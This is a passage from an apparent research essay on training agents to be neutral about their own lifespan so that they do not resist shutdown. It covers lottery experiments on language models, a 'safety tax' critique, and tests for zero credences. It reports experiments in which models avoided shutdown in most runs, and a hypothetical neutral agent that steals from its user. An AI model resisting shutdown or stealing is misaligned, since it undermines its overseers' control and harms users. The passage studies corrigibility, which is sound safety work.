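| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
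| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

POST training seems to have changed how the models handled lotteries, although they had trained only on fixed lifespans. Cullen and colleagues also checked that the models hadn't just become more random. The trained models still changed the chances at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the work at one or both lengths and worsened it at neither. They changed the chances at most 8% of the time when doing so lowered the expected score and the score at each length.

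Even in the best result, however, the models paid well above zero percent of the time. They also paid less often when the gain in expected score was small. The size of that gain is irrelevant under Neutrality, so the models seem to be weighing expected scores to some extent rather than comparing the options length by length.

The prompts gave the models the probabilities, and in the published examples both lengths had a substantial chance under both options. The researchers made the lotteries same-length, so the test doesn't show whether the models would form such credences on their own. Researchers could easily add prompts in which one of the probabilities is one in a million or zero. According to the theory, a POST-agent should switch from never paying to sometimes paying when the probability reaches zero. A language model that weighs expected scores would probably treat the one-in-a-million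 and zero cases almost alike.

### The safety tax

Thorstad argues that training agents towards POST carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In his example, an agent has two timesteps to collect two coins, or five if it presses a button. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button and collect both coins, while a POST-agent presses it only half the time. Adding more coins that the agent can reach only in the longer life makes the loss as large as we like, because the POST-agent still presses the button half the time.

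The usual score for usefulness doesn't show this loss because it compares each run with the best possible run of the same length. An agent that takes the only coin it can reach in two timesteps gets the maximum score, even if it could have collected a hundred by pressing the button. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test ordinary usefulness too.

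If Thornley's claim is true, deployed agents choose only between same-length lotteries, so they won't choose their lifespans at random. But this can make the loss larger. Suppose the agent in Thorstad's grid thinks the timer and the button each have a slight chance of failing. Pressing the button takes the agent away from the nearest coin, so it does worse at length 2 and no better at length 5. By Neutrality, it now never presses the button.

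Thornley had already accepted a drawback of this kind. In his example, Work or Steal, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. It will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next timestep, and the probability of that is 0.99 if it works and 0.01 if it steals. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing only $3, but stealing earns more at each length, so a neutral agent steals.

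Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike. He adds that a neutral agent will still let them shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to value what it neglected, for example by making theft count against a life of any length. This seems a good answer for stealing, which people can learn to penalise. It works less well for Thorstad's button, since the operators can't train a neutral agent to value a longer life without giving up its neutrality. But they could decide for themselves how long it runs, and for many tasks they would want to.

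Thorstad also asks, more broadly, whether the tax is worth accepting. He argues that existing evidence doesn't show that it is hard to build agents that shut down when their actions would lead to catastrophe. He discusses experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while working through a list of problems. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

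Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for agents that turn out to be neither fully aligned nor reliably averse to resisting shutdown. It is therefore meant for models like Grok 4, for which the simpler remedy failed. But developers would have to accept its drawbacks in every agent they trained this way, including those that would have shut down when asked.

### Looking for zeros in a language model

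Researchers can test whether a language model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. They can ask the model for its credence in a hypothesis and how probable some evidence would be if the hypothesis were true or false. Then they can give it the evidence and compare its new credence with the one Bayes' rule gives. These tests can measure how closely a model conditions, but they work poorly when a probability is zero.

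One difficulty is deciding what counts as the model's credence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the usual formula makes all of these positive, apart from rounding. But the probability that a model will write "ten" isn't its credence that it will run for ten timesteps, just as a person's chance of saying a word isn't their credence in what it describes. If the researcher asks for a number and the model answers "0%", it may be rounding down from one in a million.

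Observing choices wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. If a model never makes some choice in 4,000 independent trials, the researcher can be 95% confident only that its probability of making that choice is below about 0.075%. Ruling out a probability of one in a million would take about three million trials. The researcher would still have to infer a credence from the probability of the choice.

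Strong evidence is a better tool. A researcher could have a model start with a very low credence in some lifespan and then show it a series of independent signs that strongly favour that lifespan. Enough of these would raise any positive credence, but a credence of zero would remain zero if the model updated by conditioning. If the credence rose, the researcher couldn't tell whether it had started above zero or had risen from zero by some means other than conditioning. Either way, the model would have shown that it could recover, which is most of what its operators need.

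A credence that stayed near zero would be harder to interpret. The model's credence might be exactly zero, or the model might be treating all the signs as likely products of a single fault, as the agent with the repeated messages did earlier. Adding signs from a different source would help the researcher tell these cases apart.

To test Thornley's claim itself, the researcher would have to repeat this for each lifespan under each available action. A model could pass every general test of Bayes' rule and still be certain that one command would keep it running past timestep 10.
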